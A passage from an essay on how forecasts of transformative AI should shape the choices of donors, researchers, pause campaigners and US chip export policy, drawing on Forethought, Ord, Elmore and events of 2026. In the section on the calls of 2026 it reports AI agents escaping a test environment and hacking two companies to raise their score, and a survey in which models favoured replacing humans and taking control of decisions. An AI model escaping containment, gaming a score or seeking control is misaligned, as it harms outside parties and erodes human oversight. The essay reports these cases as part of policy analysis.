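That forecast is also uncertain. In the comments on Kaufman's post, Dickens gave a 50% chance that Anthropic would never sell shares to the public, and recalled how much the community had counted on FTX's money. Anthropic has since begun the process, and filed an amended S-1 in November 2026. But another commenter, Nick Laing, thought that most people who become rich grow more selfish as they do, and expected moderate to heavy disappointment. A donor who gives early because they expect a wave of donations may find that it never comes, though the charity will still have had the money.

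### Saving for the takeoff

William MacAskill thinks large donors should do nearly the reverse. He and Tom Davidson, who both work at Forethought, made the case in its July 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They argue that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, and that AGI is not a deadline for spending. They think most of the money should be spent during the takeoff, when a foundation could pay for AI workers instead of waiting years to recruit people. Those workers could, for example, work on defences against engineered diseases or on understanding how AI systems work.

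The investment returns support this argument less than they seem to. If ten times the money still bought only twice the research in a year, a hundredfold return would buy only four times as much. MacAskill's argument depends on AI labour removing most of the diminishing returns, so that a hundred times the money buys something like a hundred times the work. Cook and Corlouer assumed almost the opposite about the last months before AGI, using an exponent of 0.05, which means that ten times the money buys 12% more research. They thought the useful work might then happen only inside secure laboratories, and that people who expect AGI within months may not care much about being paid.

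Carol N (2026) replied to MacAskill in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, written for Manifund, which gives money to individuals to pass on as grants. According to the reply, MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks the donor should give away 30% to 50% by then.

One of Carol N's arguments is that investment returns don't affect the choice of when to give, because future donors who expect an AI boom have already invested in AI. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of all the funding this year. If the donor waits for it to become $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that others have yet to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor will supply about 1%. If a donor's impact is proportional to their share of the funding, the growth cancels out, and all that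 matters is whether other people's giving will grow for other reasons. Laing's doubts about generosity therefore count in MacAskill's favour, because if others give less, a donor who waits will supply a larger share.

Carol N also worries about who will be in charge by then, and thinks that giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds a lot like letting AI take over. Carol N would rather funders spend while people still have power, including on the 2028 US election. New organisations also need years to work out what to do and earn trust, and more money later can't speed that up. MacAskill partly agrees. He would still fund current opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and thinks the best spending will often be on preparing donors to give well during the takeoff. He also worries that his argument fails if learning to spend well takes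 real-world experience that adding more AI workers can't speed up.

Mowshowitz, quoted by a reader below the reply, was much harsher. He argued that the money will be useless if the takeoff goes badly, and that if it goes well, money will be plentiful and the chances to make a difference will mostly be gone. Carol N traced his disagreement with MacAskill to their views of the future. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value. A donor who agrees will still have a lot to fund after the danger of takeover has passed, but one who mainly wants to prevent takeover has to spend before it could happen.

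Their disagreement doesn't depend on the date of the takeoff, so a better forecast of that date wouldn't resolve it. A funder could learn more by testing how far AI labour already scales. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets, and could give a few of them ten times what they ask for. If they produced only twice the results, Coefficient Giving would have a reason to spend the rest of its money sooner.

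## A researcher's choice: which questions can wait

Researchers can also postpone questions and leave them for future AI labour. The case for postponing research on AI is older than any AI system that could help with it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered which kinds of work are worth more if done early and which are worth more if done late.

Ord gives the example of someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then find that another danger was more serious, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. If she had waited, she could have chosen her work better. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness, and he thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done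 later.

Other work is worth more when done early. The sooner a community learns that it is heading in the wrong direction, the less effort it wastes, and people who learn a skill early can use it for longer. An hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord also thought some research might have to start early because each step depends on the one before. He was least sure of this reason, since the business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

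Ord relied on a survey whose median dates for roughly human-level AI were 2040 and 2050. He therefore recommended spending about a decade on recruiting, training and choosing a direction, and doing more of the specialised research afterwards. That decade ended in 2024, and the Metaculus median for general AI is now November 2030. Most of his reason to wait no longer applies to dangers that will come with the first such systems, though it still applies to problems that come later.

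### When AI can do the research

*Which questions can't we punt?* (Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar, February 2026) added a second reason to wait. It is about AI strategy, which is research into what people should do about AI's effects on the world. The field has more open questions than its researchers have time for. At some point AI will be able to do much of this research, and more people will take an interest in it. If the world then does 100 times as much of it each year, matching a year of today's research will take under four days. Work done now will have achieved little by comparison unless somebody uses it before then or it brings the AI help sooner.

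They therefore want researchers to concentrate on decisions that people will make before the help arrives. They mark its arrival as the point when the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's, plus a month or two for the new research to become useful. They guess this is about five years away, with a range of perhaps 1.5 to 15. Counting from the essay's publication, that means early 2031, with a range from August 2027 to early 2041.

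This researcher needs to forecast when AI will become good at strategy, which could happen well before or well after AI transforms the economy. If it happens early, AI can advise on most of the big decisions, but if it happens late, people will have to make many of them with roughly today's research capacity.

According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is less clear how well they answer conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Strategic advice depends heavily on conditional questions, because a decision-maker wants to know what would happen under each option.

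The order of events matters more here than the dates. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) similarly argues that understanding which of AI's effects will come first should guide plans at least as much as timelines do. If every development comes three years earlier than expected, mostly the same questions can wait. If AI research is automated earlier but AI doesn't become good at strategy any sooner, fewer questions can wait. The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues moved the date for automated AI research much earlier, but they don't settle when AI will become good at strategy.

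### What to postpone and what to keep

Vaintrob and colleagues don't propose dropping whole fields. They divide the questions within each one, roughly as follows.

| Field | Can wait | Worth studying now |
|---|---|---|
| Space governance | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Useful concepts, coalitions, and what might come up in the medium term |
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI that could lead on to later ones |
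| Aligning superintelligence | Plans that assume it arrives in a world much like today's | Misalignment in earlier systems, and how to make them safe enough to trust with harder work |
| AI-enabled coups | Defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Coups that could happen sooner |
| Deals with AI systems | Exactly which goals would lead an AI to accept a deal instead of sabotaging | Whether AI systems will be able to make deals by the time people want them |
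| AI welfare | Exactly how companies should respond to what AI systems report about themselves | When AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and which early decisions would be hard to undo |

Vaintrob and colleagues want researchers to assume that a question about the later stages can wait unless there is a reason it can't. Others would start from the opposite assumption. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, for example, calls for much more work on neglected areas such as AI welfare and concentration of power. Vaintrob and colleagues respond to this kind of argument that importance and past neglect aren't enough to justify working on a question now, because a question few people study today may get enormous attention by the time anyone needs the answer.

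They would keep the question of which of society's checks and balances will stop working as AI takes over more jobs. For instance, officials can check power by refusing illegal orders, and that check disappears if obedient AI systems do their jobs. People have to find such weaknesses in advance, because once a check has failed, whoever benefits may be able to stop anyone from restoring it. They would also keep the questions of which early choices will be hard to reverse and which tasks people should automate first.

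More surprisingly, they would keep some quite abstract work on concepts, such as what sort of thing an AI system is, because they think AI may learn to do research within existing concepts before it can invent better ones. One reader was sceptical because this work seems the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate.

### Two questions and one year

A made-up example shows when postponing a question is right. A researcher has one year to spend on one of two equally neglected questions. The first is which checks on government power would fail if AI replaced officials, and lawmakers need the answer by 2029. The second is how countries should share the resources of space, which nobody will decide before 2040. Without any AI help, her year would be worth 10 points if spent on the first question and 40 if spent on the second.

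Suppose no AI help comes in time for the first question. For the second, either AI does 100 times as much work before 2040 or it doesn't help at all. If each doubling of the total work on a question is equally valuable, the AI work would reduce the value of her year on space to about 1% of what it would otherwise be. If *p* is the chance of AI help, the year on space is worth

40 × (1 − 0.99*p*)

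At *p* = 50%, the year on space is worth about 20 points, so she should work on space despite the 50% chance that AI will make her work redundant. At 90%, it is worth about 4 points, and she should work on checks. The two options are equally valuable when *p* is about 76%. If the year on space were worth only twice as much as the year on checks before allowing for AI, she should switch to checks at 51%. If it were worth ten times as much, she should switch at 91%.

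Ord raised this objection in the comments on the essay. He agreed that likely AI help is a reason to postpone a topic, but thought it should lower the topic's value rather than rule it out. A 50% chance of help roughly halves the value of working on the topic now, and people's best project on one topic is often more than twice as good as their best on another. He added that the help might not come in time if the takeoff happened inside one company that doesn't do this research, if AI improved more slowly at the relevant kind of thinking, or if people needed the answer earlier than expected.

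Ord's reasoning also suggests that a field should do more late-stage work than the quick first pass Vaintrob and colleagues recommend as a hedge. If two topics are equally important but one has a 90% chance of becoming redundant, he would still give it a tenth as much work as the other. In the example, a field of a hundred researchers should put about thirty on space at *p* = 90%, even though a single researcher should choose checks.

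A forecast of whether the help will come in time can help the researcher a lot. At *p* = 75%, she can expect 10.3 points by working on space. With a perfect forecast, she would work on space only in the quarter of cases where AI won't help, and could expect 17.5 points, a gain of 70%. The gain is largest there because she is almost undecided, but it is still 24% at *p* = 50% and 30% at *p* = 90%. Knowing the date of transformative AI would help her much less, unless she could also tell from it whether the research help would come before the decision.

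The date the help arrives can also matter. If AI becomes good at strategy by August 2027, the question about checks can wait too, since lawmakers don't need the answer until 2029.

### Planning for the cases without help

Cotton-Barratt accepted Ord's arithmetic but was sceptical about treating the chance of help as a discount. If research on a late question matters only when help doesn't come, the researcher should imagine those cases and ask what would be useful in them. Cotton-Barratt expected them to go worse than the cases with help, and was unsure whether people have more leverage in them or less. It might also be possible to turn a case without help into a case with help.

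The best choice can depend on why the help fails. Suppose it fails because one company secretly builds a superintelligence that nobody else can control. Probably no one would then carry out a plan for sharing space, so the year on space might be worth 4 points instead of 40. In that case, the researcher should choose checks even at *p* = 50%. If the help fails because AI remains poor at law and ethics, the plan could be worth 40 points or more, because diplomats would have nothing better to use.

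Ord agreed that planning for these cases is technically correct, but wasn't sure how much difference it would make. He thought researchers could do it fairly easily within a project, by imagining readers who have no advanced AI to advise them, but would find it harder when choosing between projects. The two versions of the space example suggest that such planning can make a large difference.

They also disagreed about how confident anyone can be that help will come. Ord finds it hard to go above 90% for most important questions, because people outside the AI companies may not have access to the best tools and because new ideas take time to spread. Cotton-Barratt thinks higher confidence is often reasonable. Before the industrial revolution, someone could sensibly have predicted that humanity would be much better at thinking about space strategy by the time anyone went to the moon. The analogy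 fits decisions about dividing up galaxies well, because so much has to happen first, but it fits poorly when a decision could come within months of the help arriving. The disagreement often won't change which questions a researcher postpones. With a threshold of 76%, a researcher who is 85% confident and one who is 97% confident would both postpone questions about space.

### Early choices that bind later ones

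If AI becomes good at strategy around 2031, it could help with nearly all the decisions after 2036, which account for 40% of the total importance in Levin's example. But people can leave a decision until then only if nothing settles it earlier.

The question of how to divide up galaxies can wait, perhaps more safely than any other question, but access to launches may not. In a November 2026 podcast published in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also considered whether the United States could use this lead to lock its rivals out of space. If it did, a country shut out in the early 2030s might have little say in a treaty in 2040, however good the research behind the treaty was. Vaintrob and colleagues allow for this by telling researchers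 to separate out the parts of late questions that come up early, which is easy to forget when a whole field is seen as postponable.

Norms can have the same effect. One reader thought the best reason to work on AI welfare now was to stop bad norms from becoming fixed before anyone had better answers.

Extra thinking also can't speed up some kinds of preparation. Another reader gave the example of monitoring and defences against biological threats. Persuading people is slow too, and Vaintrob and colleagues warn against assuming that everyone will quickly defer to AI advice. Suppose AI becomes good at strategy in January 2031, the analysis takes three months, and building a coalition around its conclusions takes two years. The coalition is ready in spring 2033, too late for a decision in 2032. To be ready in time, somebody would have to start building the coalition before knowing exactly what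 it should ask for.

AI may also have to help with many more decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress within a few years. If it takes five years, decisions might come 20 times as fast, and 100 times the research capacity would provide only five times as much work on each. A year of work done now would keep about a fifth of its value instead of a hundredth. In the example, this would raise the value of working on space from 4 points to 11 at *p* = 90%, and the researcher should no longer postpone it. But research capacity would probably keep growing, which makes postponing safer for the decisions that come last.

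### Whether anyone can check the answers

All of this assumes that the AI research is good. Vaintrob and colleagues worry that early systems might bury researchers in "convincing-seeming slop". People can check AI forecasts of elections against the results, but nobody will know for a very long time whether a scheme for dividing up galaxies was wise. So some of the questions that look safest to postpone are also ones where mistakes by AI would be hardest to catch.

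AI systems may also make the same mistakes. Gundlach (2026), in *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, asked a range of models about AI strategy and the long-term future, and found surprisingly similar preferences on many of the questions. The models' answers were relatively favorable to digital minds replacing biological humans, in some cases even when the change wasn't voluntary. The answers also generally favored letting people give up control over decisions to AI if this improved lives enough. The test took about two weeks, was designed to cost less than $20 to run, and didn't establish how much the answers depended on the wording, so it is weak evidence about the models' preferences. But if those preferences are similar, doing a hundred times as much AI research won't provide a hundred independent opinions.

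People who have already worked on a question have a better chance of noticing a bad answer. One reader compared this to hiring, which is easier when the employer knows how to do the work. This is a good reason to do a sample of the postponable research now, even where AI help is very likely. Researchers can also work on the AI help itself. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) recommends speeding up AI applications that help people reason and coordinate. The same reader wondered whether Forethought should do strategy research at all, or just try to make sure that handing it over to AI goes well.

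### If takeoff is fast

Vaintrob and colleagues assume that AI will bring small transformations before large ones. They make an exception for very fast takeoffs, in which superintelligence could arrive before AI has helped much with strategy research.

Forethought calls one such case a "silent intelligence explosion". AI has only modest effects on the world until a breakthrough lets it improve very rapidly, and people then have to deal with superintelligence using roughly today's institutions. Work on aligning superintelligence couldn't wait, because the problem would arise early. Most of the other late questions could wait more safely, because an aligned superintelligence could help with them, and if nobody managed to align it, work on questions such as space law would hardly matter. Forethought thinks people who expect this case should prepare to automate safety research.

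Forethought doesn't find the case for concentrating on this scenario very compelling, because today's systems already seem close to being able to cause large changes and technology rarely advances in big jumps. It also thinks people often aren't well placed to help if takeoff is this sudden, even though few others would be working on the problem. Its first argument has weakened since December 2025. If AI research is automated in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect, other uses of AI will have had much less time to change the world first.

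A fast takeoff can affect a researcher's choice of question even if she thinks it unlikely. Suppose she gives it a 30% chance, and expects AI to do most of the work on aligning superintelligence in every other case. If a year on that problem is worth 40 points without AI's help, its expected value is about 12 points (30% of 40), which is more than the 10 points for working on checks and balances. But her work would be useful in a fast takeoff only if an AI company could apply it within weeks.

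## A campaigner's choice: when to call for a slowdown

Campaigners can also wait to call for a slowdown in AI development until more people are ready to listen. Holly Elmore thinks they shouldn't wait. She leads PauseAI US, a group that protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause on building more advanced AI models. Elmore (2025) argued in *Enough about AI timelines* that people worried about AI had known for at least two years that the danger was too great and too close. She wanted them to talk less about dates and more about calling their representatives.

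### A request that suits any date

Elmore mainly argues that a good plan should work whether AI arrives early or late. A strategy that changes whenever a new model shortens the forecasts is probably too fragile. She thinks calling for a pause meets this standard, because the reasons for it don't depend on exactly how far AI has got. Dickens agreed in the comments, writing that forecasters will never be very confident about AI, so planners need something that works even if the forecast is wrong. He thought slowing AI down, ideally by international treaty, would work in the most scenarios.

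She also complained that forecasters almost never state timelines in terms of what people can do about AI. A forecast date might refer to AGI, the point of no return or some level of superintelligence, and a campaigner can't work out from any of these when to act.

According to Elmore, people treat the median date as a cut-off, so they abandon projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which turns out to be worse. They forget, she says, what the original project would achieve along the way. She had in mind people in her own movement who thought protests and local organising took too long and wanted to concentrate on going viral online.

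An invented example shows the mistake. Suppose a network of local groups would achieve 1 unit of good in 2026, 2 in 2027, 3 in 2028 and 4 in 2029, and its organiser's median for AGI is the end of 2028. The organiser drops the network, spends half of 2026 looking for an alternative, and finds one that achieves 2 units a year. By the median date the network would have achieved 6 units and the alternative only 5. If AGI came a year earlier, each would have achieved 3 units, so the organiser still wouldn't gain by switching. But this reasoning doesn't help with projects that achieve nothing until they are finished, such as a treaty.

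A plan can also work whenever AI arrives without being the best choice. Suppose building a mass movement is worth 4 if AI arrives in 2027 and 10 if it arrives in 2035, while lobbying the officials now in office is worth 8 if it arrives in 2027 and 5 if it arrives in 2035. If the two dates are equally likely, the movement has the higher expected value, 7 compared with 6.5. If 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, lobbying does, with 7 compared with 6. Both plans pass Elmore's test, but a campaigner still needs a forecast to choose between them.

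### Levin's five questions

Levin replied two days after Elmore's post. He agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but he thought narrower forecasts would be very useful. By timelines he meant "the distribution of the most important decisions" about building transformative AI, an idea he developed fourteen months later into the DIAL distribution. This goes a long way towards answering Elmore's complaint that forecasts have little to do with action. He listed five questions that a narrower estimate would help answer:

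- Will the current US administration, or people under its authority, make these decisions?
- Will the people who make them remember what anyone said in 2025?
- Will the decisions come so soon that graduate school or technical training costs more than it gains?
- When should philanthropists spend their money?
- How similar will the most transformative models be to today's, and so how useful is technical safety research now?

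The first two matter most to a campaign. One commenter pointed out that someone who expects transformative AI before January 2029 has more reason to specialise in persuading Republicans, while after that date the Democrats have roughly an even chance of holding the presidency. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast falls well within Donald Trump's term, while Ord's median comes after three more presidential elections. Campaigners making the same request could therefore need different allies, depending on which forecast they accept.

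Elmore could accept this without changing what she asks for. David Manheim, another commenter, thought that if the world faces mass unemployment or an existential risk, it needs the same policies whether the danger is five years away or seven, although the politics may differ.

Elmore and Levin also disagreed about whether forecasts persuade people. She thought they cause panic and invite listeners to quibble over the date. He thought they had already led people in government to pay attention to AI, and that a specific forecast can help those who vaguely assume that nothing can be done. In September 2026, Congress was alarmed by a resignation and warnings that AI could kill everyone, rather than by a new date for AGI. This supports Elmore's view, though earlier forecasts may have made members more willing to believe the warnings.

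### Whether asking early spoils a later chance

A month after Elmore's post, David Kristoffersson asked her about an objection he attributed to the researcher Carl Shulman. The objection was that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one later, when AI is improving fastest and a pause would matter most.

Elmore replied that trying to time the request was "too galaxy-brained", meaning too clever to be sound. She thinks a frightening incident will build support for a pause mainly if people already know the idea and can see how a pause would prevent such incidents. She also thinks time and conversation add to a campaign's influence rather than use it up.

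Will Aldred, another commenter, backed her with a 2022 passage by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger noted that US presidents who get laws through Congress tend to have more success with later ones, so influence grows with use. But this evidence is about successful efforts, and a campaign that asks for a pause and doesn't get one has used its influence without winning anything.

Shulman's own argument is mostly against pausing early, rather than against calling for a pause early. He made it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, while explaining why he didn't support an open letter that called for a six-month pause. He said extra time is most valuable when AI is automating its own improvement and has become powerful enough to threaten a takeover. Having six months instead of two for alignment work could then make an enormous difference. If the most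 cautious companies or countries pause voluntarily before that, the least cautious ones gain on them, and the cautious ones have less of a lead to give up when they most need the time.

Shulman's argument is against voluntary or one-sided pauses. He said he might view a binding agreement differently if all the great powers supported it, and he thought the best situation might be an international deal to regulate the pace of AI around the time it fully automates AI research. A campaigner could therefore agree with him and start working for such a deal now.

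Shulman would put a pause well down his list of requests to policymakers, because it uses a lot of political capital for the benefit it brings. He preferred measures such as requiring companies to report on the training of powerful new models, which leave governments free to arrange a pause later. He also expected much greater political support once there was clear evidence of what AI could do. But he didn't argue that people who hear a call for a pause early will be less willing to listen later, which is the claim Elmore was mainly answering.

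If campaigning now affects a later campaign's chance of success, even a small effect could decide whether to campaign now. As a made-up example, suppose an early pause is worth 1, a pause at the critical time is worth 5, and winning the first wouldn't rule out the second. A campaign now has a 5% chance of winning the early pause, so its direct value is 0.05. A later campaign has a 20% chance, and each percentage point of that chance is also worth 0.05. Campaigning now is then harmful if it lowers the later chance by more than one point. If it raises the later chance by two points, that adds 0.10, twice its direct value. Elmore and her critics disagree about whether the effect is positive or negative, and nobody can learn that from a forecast of AGI.

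### The calls of 2026

In 2026, people in the AI industry began asking for ways to slow it down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traced the change to three disclosures. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In June, it disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code, and it called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score.

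A week later, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 had signed it by the next day. Notebookcheck named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, a point Mowshowitz stressed when he endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

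Public attention rose sharply in September. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was real but inadequate given the pressure they were under. Hubinger, by then head of alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

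*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported the reaction three days later. By 17 September, 107 House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold votes on AI safeguards, according to *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had published his first essay on pacing AI on 12 September, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all backed its direction within nine hours.

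On 30 November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but said AI had reached the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and that developers needed to slow down enough to get through it safely. He outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would limit how fast AI could be used to improve itself. Among other things, he suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Campaigners could support that rule without agreeing on any date, since it would apply whenever a company had a new model.

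### What 2026 shows about asking early

These events count against the strong claim that an early request ruins a later one. Campaigners had already called for a six-month pause in 2023. In October 2025, the AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Shulman noted that the heads of several leading AI companies had signed a statement about extinction risk but not the letter calling for a pause. That refusal didn't stop the industry's leaders from later supporting a milder request. Altman said that OpenAI had helped word the employees' letter.

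Elmore was also right that it helps to have an idea in circulation before a crisis. The phrase "pace the frontier" was in the July letter. State legislators used it on 4 September in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), calling recent AI behaviour a "warning shot", and Amodei put it in the title of his essay eight days later. When Coxon resigned, people who wanted a slowdown already had a phrase for their request. But the phrase came from AI company employees who were asking for much less than Elmore, and it is unclear from these events how much years of protest contributed.

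Shulman's view also has some support. As he had expected, political interest grew after people saw evidence of what AI could do. The employees wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which was his main worry about voluntary pauses. Similarly, Amodei wrote in September that democracies could slow down only as far as US companies' lead over China allowed. The employees may also have chosen a mild request because calls for a pause had become politically damaging, but there is no way to know how many would have signed a stronger one.

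Nobody has yet had the kind of success that Hubinger thought would lead to more. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

Most of Amodei's critics objected to him and his company rather than to his timing. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of regulation and makers of small custom models can't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race was dangerous but didn't want the industry to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *There's a Right Way to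 Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) also wanted regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. After the second essay, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". A company's chief executive can't overcome these objections by choosing a better time, but a coalition with fewer financial interests in AI might have more success with the same request.

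### What a forecast could have foretold

New AI abilities prompted the April disclosure, and the July letter came just after an incident. Attention surged in September after one researcher decided to resign. The November essay had no obvious trigger. It came out on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release and within a month of METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic had sped up. That finding may have influenced the essay.

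A good forecast of AI's hacking abilities would have been useful in the spring and summer, but forecasters had done worst on cybersecurity in Epoch AI's review of 2025. A general forecast of AGI would have been less useful, because a campaigner who waited even for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo in August expected around November 2027, would have missed the September opening by more than a year.

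No timeline could have revealed when Coxon would resign. But campaigners could reasonably have expected some public warning from inside the industry, especially after the July letter, and could have prepared for one without knowing its date. On 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Pachocki as saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

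That preparation matters because an opportunity can pass within days. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that the House recess would start at the end of the following week, which left less than two weeks after Coxon's resignation to get a vote before members left. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Even a finished bill might not have passed, but someone who started drafting after the resignation had almost no chance. Amodei didn't publish his outline of legislation until late November.

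### Elections and summits

Campaigners knew years in advance that the midterm elections would be on 3 November 2026. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that legislators had suddenly realised they could gain politically by cracking down on AI. The approaching vote also made people suspicious. Sacks said that if the companies didn't slow down voluntarily, their calls for a slowdown would turn out to be a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop".

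The Democrats won the midterms, and the new Congress takes office in January 2027. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a law to slow AI needs either his signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Campaigners who accept Lifland and colleagues' forecast therefore have to persuade Trump or a large number of Republicans. Those who expect the decisive choices in the 2030s can spend more of their time on future candidates.

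International dates are less firm, but campaigners can also work towards them. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, Al Jazeera reported. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. Hassabis endorsed the call. Campaigners who want a particular clause in the compact have to reach officials while they are negotiating the text, probably months before leaders meet to sign it.

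A forecast of AI progress can help campaigners decide how much to rely on such a summit. Suppose the G20 agrees a compact in November 2027 and governments need a year to put it into effect. On Redwood Research's April estimate, the compact would have a better than 70% chance of taking effect before AI research is fully automated. On Lifland and colleagues' November forecast, it would probably come too late. But that forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a successful campaign could delay full automation beyond the forecast date.

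Campaigners who accept the November forecast therefore have reason to seek some agreements that can take effect before the summit. The United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and campaigners could ask both governments to use it to warn each other when AI begins doing most AI research.

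## A government's choice: restricting chip exports

The United States has been trying to slow AI development in China since October 2022, mainly by restricting exports of the chips that companies use to train and run large models. Whether this policy protects America's lead or eventually undermines it could depend on when transformative AI arrives.

The restrictions reduce the computing power that Chinese companies can buy. This affects their AI systems within a year or two, roughly the time it takes to install chips and train a model on them. But the restrictions also leave Chinese chipmakers with a large home market and little American competition, and give the Chinese government more reason to subsidise them. Eventually, China might make more AI chips than it would have imported without the restrictions. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US export controls on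 AI and semiconductors*, the controls could stop China from using advanced AI on a large scale if AI advances quickly, but if it advances slowly, China will probably learn to make the chips itself, and American companies will have lost the revenue for nothing.

In his Forethought essay, Ord says the export controls may well have backfired by 2035, because China will have had 13 years to get good at making chips. He adds that the White House considered this danger while drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. If so, a view about AI timelines helped shape the policy.

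Ord names no official or document to support this, and the government gave other reasons in public. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), that China uses advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The only AI date in the announcement is 2030, the year by which China hoped to lead the world in AI. Press releases rarely record officials' private worries, so Ord may be right. But the military uses the Bureau cited would have been a reason for the controls even if transformative AI were fifty years away.

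### Four years of changing rules

The 2022 rules restricted both chips and the means of making them. Exporters needed licences to sell China the most advanced chips. They also needed licences to supply equipment to Chinese factories making logic chips with modern transistor designs at 14 or 16 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean denser circuits). Similar limits applied to memory chips, and Americans needed a licence to help such factories. The equipment restrictions hold back China's own chip industry, which the chip restrictions encourage.

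In October 2023 the government extended the controls to more products and countries. It also added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries to a trade blacklist, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains. Foundries then needed a licence to send these companies the chips they had ordered. In December 2024 the government added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor.

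The Biden administration's last major step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion rule, which limited how much computing power many other countries could import. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. tightens controls on advanced computing chips and global AI diffusion* (2025), the allocation through 2027 was 790 million units of processing performance, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It had already restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier limits.

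In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications to sell the more powerful H200 to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them. A company may ship China no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips first.

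The latest change, on 16 November, tightened the restrictions. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which rules on physical exports did not prevent. According to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need additional licences. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain them, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

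Relations with Beijing seem to have influenced the timing of these decisions more than any forecast did. Trump suggested that the Commerce Department may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" between the US and China.

### How far behind China is

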